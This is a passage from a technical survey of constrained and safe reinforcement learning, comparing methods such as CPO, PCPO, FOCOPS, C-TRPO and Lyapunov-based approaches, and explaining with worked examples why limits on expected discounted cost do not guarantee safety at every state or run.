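On PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach a target, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to recover, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for the PID method. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, CSPO took 5.2 epochs, PPO-Lagrangian 14.0 and the PID method 8.9. CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks. On the other three, the fastest was APPO, which also combines a multiplier with a squared penalty but does not adjust the penalty to the slope. On HalfCheetah, APPO took 3.2 epochs and CSPO took 8.2. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's slower recoveries to steep regions, where it takes more cautious steps to preserve reward. CSPO's reward preservation was close to 1 on most tasks.

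Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. CSPO had about 66 violations on PointGoal, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, but the two were nearly equal on Ant, at 123 and 122, and CSPO had more on PointButton, with 104 compared with 83. Time to safety also does not measure how serious a violation is, since three epochs at an average cost of 26 count the same as three at 100.

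## How do trust-region and Lyapunov methods keep each new policy near the budget?

Trust-region and Lyapunov methods try to keep each new policy from exceeding the budget, whereas multiplier methods raise the penalty on cost only after a policy has exceeded it. Before each update, trust-region and Lyapunov methods estimate the new policy's expected cost and rule out changes that would make it too high. This is difficult because the agent has no data from the new policy and has to make the estimate from trajectories of the current one.

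### Predicting a policy's cost before running it

The prediction starts from the cost advantage of an action. Let V_C(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards under the current policy π, and let Q_C(s,a) be the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage is the difference,

A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) − V_C(s),

so a positive value means that the action leads to more cost than usual.

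Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that these advantages add up to the exact difference between two policies. Follow a trajectory of a new policy π′ and add up the discounted advantages, using V_C from the old policy. On average, the advantage at each step equals the cost, plus γ times V_C at the next state, minus V_C at the current state. Every V_C term therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the one for the starting state. What remains is the total cost of the new policy minus that of the old one:

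J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s,a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′.

Here d^π′ is the set of discounted visit frequencies of the new policy, scaled to add up to 1.

The agent can't use this formula directly, because it has no sample of the states that the new policy visits. Achiam and colleagues substitute the states in the existing data. The result is the surrogate constraint of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO):

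J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s,a)] ≤ d, with s drawn from d^π and a from π′.

To estimate the left side, the agent weights each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the new policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the old policy's.

When the delivery vehicle makes only one choice per trip, every policy visits the same states, so the surrogate is exact. Adding a second decision shows what can go wrong. Suppose the vehicle first accepts, with probability q, a job that leads to the junction, then takes route B there with probability p. Its expected cost without discounting is 10qp. At q = p = 0.4, the cost is 1.6, which is within the budget of 2.5.

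If both probabilities rise to 0.51, the surrogate adds 0.44 for each change and predicts a total cost of 2.48, so the new policy passes the check. Its true cost is 10 × 0.51² = 2.60. The prediction is too low because it assumes that 40 per cent of trips still reach the junction, when 51 per cent now do. The error is 10 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.12, and it shrinks quickly with smaller steps, since halving both changes would cut it to a quarter.

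### How wrong the prediction can be

CPO limits each step with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average divergence over the states in the data may not exceed δ. For the vehicle with a single choice and p = 0.25, δ = 0.01 lets p rise to about 0.31.

The bound on the error takes three steps.

1. Let Ā(s) be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state s, and let ε be its largest absolute value over all states. The surrogate's error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total absolute difference between d^π′ and d^π.
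2. The two policies visit different states only because they act differently. Achiam and colleagues prove that the total difference in visits is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in action probabilities. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single different action can change every later state.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, a result from information theory, the average difference in action probabilities is at most √(δ/2).

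Multiplying these together gives Proposition 2 of the paper. If a new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint and stays within the trust region, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is vacuous. An ε of 1 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. For the second term to fall below 100, ε would have to be under about 0.07 in every state, including states the agent has never visited. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the term about 5,600 times ε, against a maximum cost of 200.

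The proposition is more useful for showing what the possible excess depends on. The excess grows with the square root of the trust-region size δ, so halving it requires reducing δ to a quarter. It also grows roughly with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a much stronger guarantee. It adds the error term to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget:

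J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s,a)] + β√KL ≤ d, with β = √2·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

A similar penalty applies to the reward. If the first policy is feasible, every later policy is feasible too, and the reward never falls. The trouble is the size of β, which is about 14,000 with the numbers above. A policy with 10 units of budget to spare, and no predicted change in cost, could move only until the KL divergence reached 0.0000005. That is about 20,000 times less than δ = 0.01. (In practice ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, which would allow somewhat larger steps, but nobody knows ε in advance.)

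CPO therefore drops the error term and relies on a fixed trust region. This gives up the guarantee of feasibility and leaves only Proposition 2, which requires an exact solution and exact expectations, and implementations used in practice have neither.

### The update that CPO runs

A policy network has thousands of parameters or more, so CPO simplifies the problem near the current policy. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the predicted reward, b the gradient of the predicted cost, and c = J_C − d the current excess, which is negative if there is budget to spare. The reward and cost become straight slopes. The KL divergence needs a second-order approximation, because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. With H as its matrix of second derivatives, the problem is to

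maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The solution involves two multipliers, a price ν for cost and a price λ for distance:

x = (1/λ) × H⁻¹(g − νb).

The policy follows the reward gradient minus the priced cost gradient, much as in a multiplier method. But CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, so the price has no old excesses to work off. With a single constraint there is a closed formula. Write u = gᵀH⁻¹g, v = gᵀH⁻¹b and w = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the cost limit binds,

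λ² = (u − v²/w) / (2δ − c²/w) and ν = (v + λc)/w.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. (Real trust regions are far smaller.) Let g = (3, 4), b = (0, 10) and c = −6. Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which would raise the cost by 8 when only 6 units remain. With the limit, the formulas give λ = 3.75 and ν = 0.175, and the step becomes (0.8, 0.6). It uses the remaining 6 units exactly, and its predicted reward gain is 4.8, compared with 5 for the unconstrained step.

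If the same policy were 6 units over the budget, the step would be (0.8, −0.6). CPO would predict a return to the budget in one update, with no change in reward. If it were 12 units over, no step inside the circle could remove the excess. CPO then ignores reward and takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/w) × H⁻¹b,

which is (0, −1) here and leaves a predicted excess of 2.

Inverting H takes too much computation for a large network, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations. It then runs a backtracking line search, which tests the proposed step on the sampled surrogate cost and KL divergence and shortens the step until both tests pass. The line search corrects errors from the straight-line approximation of the surrogate. It can't correct errors in the surrogate itself because it uses the same data, so the two-decision vehicle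 at q = p = 0.51 would pass both tests.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in 2017 on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" attempted both tasks, and a simple humanoid attempted only Circle. Budgets ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and humanoid in Circle.

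The experiments compared CPO with a primal-dual method that updates its multiplier gradually but uses the same trust region and line search. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and held it there. The primal-dual method usually reached a feasible policy eventually, but its cost often overshot or undershot the limit along the way. In Ant-Circle, it roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits, but could greatly reduce reward.

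A fixed penalty did even worse in Ant-Circle. With a coefficient of 1, the ant incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

In every task except Point-Gather, however, CPO's constraint applied to an enlarged cost, and the main comparison measured that enlarged cost too. The researchers trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added this probability to the cost. This cost shaping warns the agent before it reaches an unsafe state. It also adds a safety margin, because the real cost is lower than the constrained one. The margin almost completely absorbed CPO's approximation errors. Without shaping, CPO came close to the limit but did not reliably stay below it.

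### Projecting the policy back

If CPO's current policy is far over the budget, its optimisation problem has no solution and it has to switch to the recovery step. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids the switch by splitting each update into two steps. It first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint.

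In the example with the circle, the reward step is (0.6, 0.8) and the nearest point with a cost increase of at most 6 is (0.6, 0.6). The predicted reward gain is 4.2, less than CPO's 4.8, because PCPO shortens the step along the second parameter without lengthening it along the first. If the policy starts 12 units over the budget, PCPO moves to (0.6, −1.2) and removes the whole predicted excess at once. But that step has length 1.34, so it leaves the trust region, and the predictions are less reliable there.

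PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO when it starts from a feasible policy. If the starting policy is over the budget, δ in the bound increases by a term proportional to the square of the excess, so the worst case gets worse as the excess grows.

The projection formula in the PCPO paper adds the expected advantage to J_C without multiplying it by 1/(1 − γ), although the paper's definitions require that factor. With γ = 0.99, an implementation that copies the formula would underestimate every change in cost by a factor of 100. Belouadah and colleagues include the factor when they restate the method.

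Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two of the earlier robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. Averaged over the four tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 per cent more reward than the methods they compared it with. However, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) noted in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that PCPO's results were not consistently better than CPO's.

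Their own method, FOCOPS, sets out to remove two of CPO's three sources of error. Sampling error remains, but the straight-line approximations and the approximate matrix inverse both disappear. The idea is to forget the network for a moment and ask which policy of any kind would be the best update. The answer has a simple form:

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp((A_R(s,a) − νA_C(s,a))/λ),

where A_R is the advantage for reward. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and those with a high cost advantage become less likely. For the vehicle with one choice, the odds of taking B are multiplied by e^((1 − 10ν)/λ). With λ = 1 and ν = 0.05, a vehicle that took B on 25 per cent of trips would now take it on about 35 per cent. With ν = 0.2, the figure would fall to 11 per cent. At ν = 0.1, the correct multiplier from the previous section, nothing changes.

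FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π* with ordinary gradient steps, skipping any sampled state where the network already differs too much from the old policy. CPO's bound holds for π* but may not hold for the trained network.

The practical version departs further from the theory. Finding the right λ and ν would require summing or integrating over all actions in every state, so Zhang and colleagues fix λ by trial and error and adjust ν with the usual multiplier update. This makes FOCOPS a multiplier method with a carefully controlled step size. It no longer solves for the ν that would keep the next policy within the budget, and ν can lag behind the cost, as in other multiplier methods.

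*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) follows PCPO in improving reward first and projecting second, but uses ordinary gradients for both steps. Its main theoretical aim is to close the gap between the bounds, which assume exact advantages, and most programs, which use generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE blends estimates that look different distances ahead, with weights set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. (This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier.) A higher λ relies less on the learned value function and more on the recorded costs.

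Their method, CUP, has bounds that hold for every λ and include CPO's as the special case λ = 0. For other values of λ, the error term contains the factor γλ(|S| − 1) + 1, where |S| is the number of states. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and only 1,000 states, this factor is about 940, and for a robot with continuous states it has no upper limit. An earlier preprint, *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), described the new bounds as tighter than CPO's, and its formula had |S| in the denominator. The later paper moved |S| to the numerator and says that the bounds unify earlier ones. The bounds show how GAE fits into the theory but give no practical limit on cost.

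### A barrier inside the trust region

CPO's cost constraint has no effect until the trust region reaches the limit, so a policy can take full-size steps toward the limit, and a small error in the last step can then push its cost over the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit to this and to noisy estimates of the cost advantage. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier term to the KL divergence it uses to measure distance between policies. The term grows as the predicted cost uses up the remaining budget, so policies near the limit count as far away.

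With a logarithmic barrier, the added distance depends on z, the fraction of the remaining budget that the update would use:

β × (−log(1 − z) − z).

This is tiny for small z and infinite at z = 1. If β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use at most about 13 per cent of the remaining budget. If a policy has 10 units left, the first update could use 1.3 of them and the next could use about 1.2 of the remaining 8.7, so the predicted cost can approach the budget but never reach it.

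Unlike interior-point policy optimization, C-TRPO slows the policy's approach to the budget without changing the objective, so the delivery vehicle's policy can get arbitrarily close to p = 0.25. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with continuous updates, exact gradients and a sufficiently flexible policy, never leaves the safe set and that its reward converges to that of the best safe policy.

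The practical algorithm has to predict the new policy's cost with the same surrogate as CPO, so prediction errors can still take the policy over the budget. As β shrinks to zero, the update becomes CPO's. The experiments use a different barrier, built from x log x instead of −log x, because it performed better. Its value at the limit is finite, and with β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use all of the remaining budget once that is 0.01 or less, although the algorithm still rejects any step with a predicted cost above the limit.

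When a policy exceeds the budget, C-TRPO reduces cost and ignores reward, as CPO does in recovery. It continues until the cost falls to 80 per cent of the budget, so with a budget of 25, training on reward resumes at 20. Without this gap, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks. It earned about as much reward as the best of them, and its final policies were within the budget, unlike those of CPO and CUP. C-TRPO's total excess over the budget during training was close to PCPO's and clearly lower than that of the methods with high rewards. P3O, the exact-penalty method, had an even lower total excess, but it earned less reward because it stayed well below the limit. FOCOPS and CUP earned high rewards but had high total excess, which fits their reliance on gradual multiplier updates.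 Separate tests showed that the barrier and the delayed return from recovery each reduced violations.

### Lyapunov functions: an allowance for every state

The surrogate can fail because the new policy may visit different states, but that would not matter if the new policy were acceptable in every state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) bases its method on this idea. In control engineering, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as energy, that never increases as the system runs, and engineers use it to prove that the system is stable. In this method, the quantity is an allowance L(s) for the cost that the agent may still incur from state s onwards.

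The method needs a feasible baseline policy π_B to start from. It looks for a nonnegative function L such that L(s_0) ≤ d at the starting state and, in every state s,

E[C(s,a) + γL(s′)] ≤ L(s)

when the baseline chooses the action. The allowance in each state has to cover the next cost and the allowance in the next state. Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state is feasible too. To see why, apply the inequality again and again along the new policy's trajectories:

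L(s_0) ≥ E[C_0 + γL(s_1)] ≥ E[C_0 + γC_1 + γ²L(s_2)] ≥ …

The allowances at the end of the chain are never negative, so the sum of the costs can't exceed L(s_0). Hence J_C(π) ≤ L(s_0) ≤ d.

The baseline's own expected cost, V_C, is one such function, but a poor choice. It forbids the new policy to cost more in any state, so nobody can use the spare budget. Chow and colleagues add a constant allowance e to every step. With discounting, this adds e/(1 − γ) to L(s_0), so the largest permissible value is

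e = (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_B)),

and the inequality reduces to a limit on the new policy's average cost advantage:

Σ_a π(a|s) A_C(s,a) ≤ e in every state s.

If the budget is 25, the baseline's expected cost is 15 and γ = 0.99, then e = (1 − 0.99) × (25 − 15) = 0.1. If the average advantage is at most 0.1 in every state, it is also at most 0.1 when averaged over the states the new policy visits. By the exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies, the total cost then rises by at most 0.1/0.01 = 10, which keeps it within the budget. Unlike CPO's bound, this argument needs no limit on how far the policy moves.

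The two-decision vehicle shows the difference. Its baseline, q = p = 0.4, costs 1.6 and makes 1.4 decisions per trip on average. This leaves 0.9 of the 2.5 budget, or 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 per decision, so L = 2.5 at the start and L = 4 + 0.64 = 4.64 at the junction. At the junction, the new policy must satisfy 10p ≤ 4.64, so p is at most 0.464. At the start, it must satisfy 4.64q ≤ 2.5, so q is at most 0.538. If p and q are both at these limits, the cost is 10 × 0.464 × 0.538 = 2.5, which equals the budget. The policy q = p = 0.51, which passed CPO's check and cost 2.60, fails at the junction because p exceeds 0.464.

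The inequality applies at every state, but the guarantee covers only the expected total cost from the start. At the junction the allowance is 4.64, almost twice the budget for the whole trip. It can exceed the budget because only some trips reach the junction, and the lower costs of trips that end early keep the overall average within the budget. The allowance also limits only the average future cost, so a vehicle whose policy satisfies every inequality can still take B and incur a cost of 10. Satisfying the inequality at a state therefore does not show that the state is safe.

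The allowance also excludes some good policies. With q = p = 0.5, the vehicle would incur a cost of exactly 2.5, but p would exceed its limit of 0.464. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable L admits the best policy if the baseline is already close enough to it, which is hard to verify without knowing the best policy. They first proposed choosing the allowances with the largest possible sum, which puts the entire surplus on the state the baseline visits least. In the example, that state is the junction, so p could rise to 0.625 while q stayed at 0.4. The constant allowance spreads the surplus more evenly and is easier to calculate.

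One update rarely reaches the best policy, so the method repeats the update, using each new policy as the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, all later ones are too, and that performance never gets worse. These results require a known model and exact calculations, and they don't guarantee that the sequence ends at the best policy.

One test of the method used a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, where the agent had to reach a goal quickly while crossing no more than 5 obstacles on average. With a known model, the iterated method produced policies that stayed within the limit and earned good returns at every density of obstacles. A Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to break the limit as obstacles became more common. Versions with neural networks started from a random policy, and once they had found a safe one, all their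 later policies stayed safe.

### Lyapunov methods with continuous actions

A robot has infinitely many states, so an algorithm can't check an inequality at each of them. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) propose two ways around this in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. The simpler one averages the inequalities over the states in the data and requires each change to the network's parameters to satisfy the averaged constraint. With a constant allowance, this constraint is the same as CPO's surrogate constraint. CPO is therefore a Lyapunov method without the check at each state, which is what kept the guarantee from depending on the states the new policy visits.

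The alternative is to correct actions one at a time. A network proposes an action a_θ, and a final layer moves it as little as possible until it satisfies the inequality in the current state. If k is the slope of the baseline's Q_C with respect to the action, and a_B is the baseline's action, the corrected action is

a = a_θ − m × k, with m = max(0, (k·(a_θ − a_B) − e)/(k·k)).

(The paper prints a plus sign before the correction, which would push the action further beyond the limit.) Suppose the baseline drives at 1 metre per second, the network proposes 1.8, each extra metre per second adds 2 to the expected future cost, and the allowance is 0.4. Then m = (1.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0.3, and the robot drives at 1.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 metres per second. This restores the check at each state, but its accuracy depends on the learned Q_C and the straight-line approximation around the baseline's action.

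In simulated running and gathering tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while a Lagrangian method's cost hovered around it. The Lyapunov version that corrects actions often worked better than the one that restricts parameters. In a harder navigation task, a wheeled robot had to reach its goal while limiting the total energy of its collisions. Every method, including both Lyapunov versions, ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned functions, randomness in the task and a very strict limit. They still put one of the policies on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided people and furniture.

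Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, replace the correction with a logarithmic barrier. For each sampled state, their method (LBPO) adds a penalty that becomes infinite as the cost advantage reaches the allowance e. LBPO starts from a policy trained only to reduce cost. They also question how much of the earlier methods' compliance comes from the constraint rather than from the recovery step that follows a violation. To test this, they built BACKTRACK, which has no constraint. It improves reward if the latest policy is within the budget and reduces cost otherwise.

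They ran the methods on twelve Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25. On the four tasks with a four-legged robot, none of the safe methods earned more than 8 per cent of the reward of unconstrained PPO, so their low costs there are not very informative. The table shows averages over the other eight tasks.

| Method | Share of policies over budget during training | Final reward, with PPO = 1 |
|---|---|---|
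| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 0.47 |
| CPO | 55% | 0.21 |
| Lyapunov with corrected actions | 49% | 0.30 |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 0.45 |
| LBPO | 6% | 0.38 |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery is enough to explain how CPO and the corrected-action method perform. The averages support a slightly weaker claim. CPO had fewer policies over the budget than BACKTRACK on seven of the eight tasks, so its constraint probably has some effect, but CPO earned less than half as much reward. More than half of CPO's policies still broke the limit that each update was supposed to respect. LBPO came much closer to keeping every policy within the budget, except on PointGoal2, where 34 per cent of its policies were over. On that task, even training on cost alone did not produce a safe policy.

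## Why does a bound on expected cost not hold at every visited state?

Even if an algorithm keeps every policy within its budget, the agent can still visit states where harm is likely or even certain, because the budget limits only the discounted cost averaged over all runs from the start. This would be true even if the agent knew its environment perfectly. An agent that learns from samples can also misestimate this average.

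A bound can hold at a state in two senses, and a budget d on expected cost guarantees neither. In the strict sense, the agent commits no violation at that state or afterwards. In the weaker sense, V_C(s), the expected future cost from state s, is at most d.

The delivery vehicle's best policy, for example, takes route B on a quarter of trips. At the junction, before the vehicle chooses a route, V_C is 2.5, so the bound holds in the weaker sense. Once the vehicle is on route B, it can no longer avoid the remaining cost of 10, which is four times the budget. On route A the remaining cost is zero. The constraint only requires the average to stay within the budget of 2.5, and one trip at 10 and three at zero average exactly that.

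### Averages over runs and starting states

Even when the expected cost is within its limit, the actual cost can vary widely from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, and the agent can do it any number of times. Going right ends the run. If expected damage may not exceed c, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c).

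For c = 5 this probability is 5/6. About 17 per cent of runs end with no damage, 33 per cent with more than 5 units ((5/6)⁶ = 0.33), and almost 3 per cent with 20 or more. An agent that counts its moves could instead go left exactly five times and then right. It would earn the same average reward and never exceed 5 units. Both policies satisfy the limit on expected damage, so the limit gives no reason to prefer the second.

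The counting policy has to keep track of past damage. Altman's theorem that memoryless policies are sufficient holds for limits on expected cost but not for a limit on every run. The only memoryless policy that never exceeds 5 units is the one that always goes right and earns nothing. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares limits on expected average cost with limits that hold along each run with probability 1. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for certain classes of problems, but in many nontrivial problems they have different feasible and optimal policies.

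The expected cost also averages over starting states. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use emergency braking as an example. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.1, and 5 per cent of runs start at that speed only 30 metres from an obstacle. Those runs end in a collision whatever the policy does, and they use half the budget. The policy can then cause avoidable collisions in about one in 19 of the remaining runs and still meet the budget. The expected cost does not show which starting states are dangerous.

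Ma and colleagues therefore require V_C(s) ≤ d from every feasible starting state, meaning one from which some policy can achieve it. If all starting states are feasible, any policy that meets this stricter requirement also meets the ordinary budget, which limits only the average of V_C(s) over starting states, but a policy that meets the budget may not meet the stricter requirement. They also state a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the best policy under the stricter requirement earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the ordinary budget. But when all starting states are feasible, the stricter requirement only removes policies and so cannot increase the best reward. The theorem can then hold only if the best rewards under the two requirements are equal.

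Their requirement still limits only the average cost measured from the start of a run. If every trip starts at the junction, the vehicle that takes B a quarter of the time meets this requirement.

### Discounting

With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen at step 500 and has a cost of 1 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066 to the expected discounted cost. Violations at every step from 500 onwards add 0.0066/(1 − 0.99) = 0.66, so a robot that is safe only for the first 500 steps still meets a budget of 1. Delaying a violation by 69 steps halves its discounted cost, so a policy can meet the budget by causing the same harm later.

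*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* calculates how much discounting weakens a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose a designer wants at most a probability δ of any violation in a run of n steps, and so allows an expected δ/n violations per step, with both sides discounted. The guarantee is then only that the probability is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹).

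The humanoid robot in the paper makes 50 decisions a second for 10 seconds, or 500 steps in total. For a run of that length and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so a limit meant to keep the probability of a violation at or below 1 per cent guarantees only that it stays at or below about 30 per cent. A policy that is safe for 499 steps and then has a 30 per cent chance of violating the constraint on the last one would satisfy the limit. Dividing the limit by κ restores the 1 per cent guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

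*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves that a policy is safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ if its expected discounted number of violations is at most δγᵀ. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, this limit is 0.000066. The guarantee does not cover steps after T. If a task has no fixed end, the limit shrinks towards zero as the required period of safety grows.

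Discounting has a coherent interpretation in one case, when each run incurs a cost at most once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) ensures this by treating unsafe states as final. The expected discounted cost then equals the probability of failure before a random stopping time, where the run continues after each step with probability γ, so the budget is an exact limit on that probability. But with γ = 0.99 these hypothetical runs last 100 steps on average, and only 0.66 per cent of them get past step 500. The budget therefore reflects the probability of failure in the real task only if that task has a similar length.

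### A limit at the start only

The standard constraint limits expected cost only from the starting state, and Chow and colleagues write it that way explicitly. The same limit may therefore not hold from a state that the agent reaches later.

Suppose the agent is in state s at step t with probability ρ. If costs are never negative, everything that happens before step t, and in runs that are somewhere else at that step, adds at least zero to the total. The contribution from s alone therefore can't exceed the budget:

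γᵗ × ρ × V_C(s) ≤ J_C(π) ≤ d, so V_C(s) ≤ d / (γᵗρ).

Without discounting, the bound for route B is 2.5/0.25 = 10, which equals the cost at the junction. If only 1 per cent of trips reached the junction, the bound there would be 250. The vehicle could then take B every time it reached the junction, and its expected cost per trip would be only 0.1.

The bound gets weaker for states that are rarer or come later. With a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 6,800 for a state that 1 per cent of runs reach at step 100. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the budget allows the agent to violate the constraint at every step from then on. The bound is therefore poorly suited to safety, since emergencies are usually rare states. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) points out that a limit on every transition also bounds the expected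 cost at each state, whereas an ordinary CMDP does not.

A limit set at the start can also be too strict later. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend an average of at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states. Half of all runs enter a region where the agent spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever it does. The other half reach a state y with two options. Option b earns 20 per step and puts the agent in bad states 10 per cent of the time, while option a earns 10 per step and puts it there less often.

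Choosing b would give an average of 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15 per cent, so the agent has to choose a. But if it had started at y, it could have chosen b and stayed within the limit. In effect, the limit at y is 5 per cent, because 0.5 × (20 + 5) = 12.5.

This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the best policy from the start is also the best from any state it reaches. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv blames the form of the constraint and says that limits on individual sample paths avoid the problem. Chong and colleagues defend a modified principle in which the policy is still optimal at y for a constraint that accounts for the allowance already used. They also concede that Haviv's objection is legitimate. An agent at y has not used any allowance and knows it will never enter the bad region, yet what it may do depends on runs that did enter it. They add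 that the modified constraint can be unreasonably loose at states the agent is unlikely to visit.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe the same difficulty as a lack of time consistency. A plan is time consistent if the decisions optimal at the start remain optimal when someone solves the problem again later. Expected value is a time-consistent measure of risk, but a problem that maximises one expected value subject to a limit on another may still be time inconsistent. A policy that is optimal now can become infeasible when the decision maker reassesses the risk. This is one reason to place separate limits on later parts of a run or use other risk measures.

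### Costs that cancel

The bound on V_C(s) depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Wachi and colleagues restrict costs to values between 0 and 1 and note that their proofs depend on this restriction. Zhao and colleagues, however, define a CMDP so that a cost can be any real number.

Suppose the speed limit is 30 kilometres per hour and the designer defines the cost as the car's speed minus 30. A car that drives at 50 for ten steps and at 10 for another ten has a total cost of 200 − 200 = 0. It satisfies a budget of zero, although it was speeding half the time. If the cost counted only the excess, max(0, speed − 30), the total would be 200.

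The same cancellation can occur in a method meant to limit the cost of every step. Zhao and colleagues describe multiplier methods that subtract λ(C − w) from the reward at each step, where C is the step's cost and w is the limit per step. If λ is the same at all steps and there is no discounting, the total penalty depends only on the sum of the costs, so a step below the limit can offset one above it.

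Negative costs can be harmless if they are small enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* assigns a cost of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe step and −δ/n to each safe one. The costs of a safe run of n steps add up to −δ, so the negative costs only spread a budget of δ over the run.

### Turning expected cost into a probability

If costs are never negative, however, a limit on their average also limits how often they can be large. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run's total cost is k or more is at most the expected total cost divided by k. For the vehicle, the probability of a cost of 10 or more is therefore at most 2.5/10 = 25 per cent, which is also the actual probability.

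The reply is strongest when each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, the case in which a budget of 0.01 keeps the probability of any violation to at most 1 per cent. If N is the number of violations in a run, this follows because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ Σ Pr(violation at step t) = E[N].

This is a real safety guarantee, and it comes from an ordinary CMDP.

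It can be stricter than necessary. The expected number of violations equals the probability of having any, multiplied by the average number in runs that have at least one:

E[N] = Pr(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1].

If a robot enters a forbidden area in 1 per cent of runs and stays there for 50 steps each time, the expected number of steps in violation, E[N], is 0.5. The robot meets a 1 per cent limit on the probability of violation, but its E[N] is 50 times a budget of 0.01. Ending each run at its first violation would make the two measures equal, because N could then only be 0 or 1.

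The designer also has to know that some policy can meet such a small budget. For a guarantee of 99 per cent safety over 500 steps, the corresponding theorem in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* assumes that some policy is safe with a probability of at least 99.998 per cent.

With a budget of 25, a common choice in the experiments described so far, the inequality says only that the probability of a violation is at most 25. Every probability is at most 1, so this rules out nothing. All of the following policies have an expected total of exactly 25 in runs of 1,000 steps:

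| Violations in each run that has any | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

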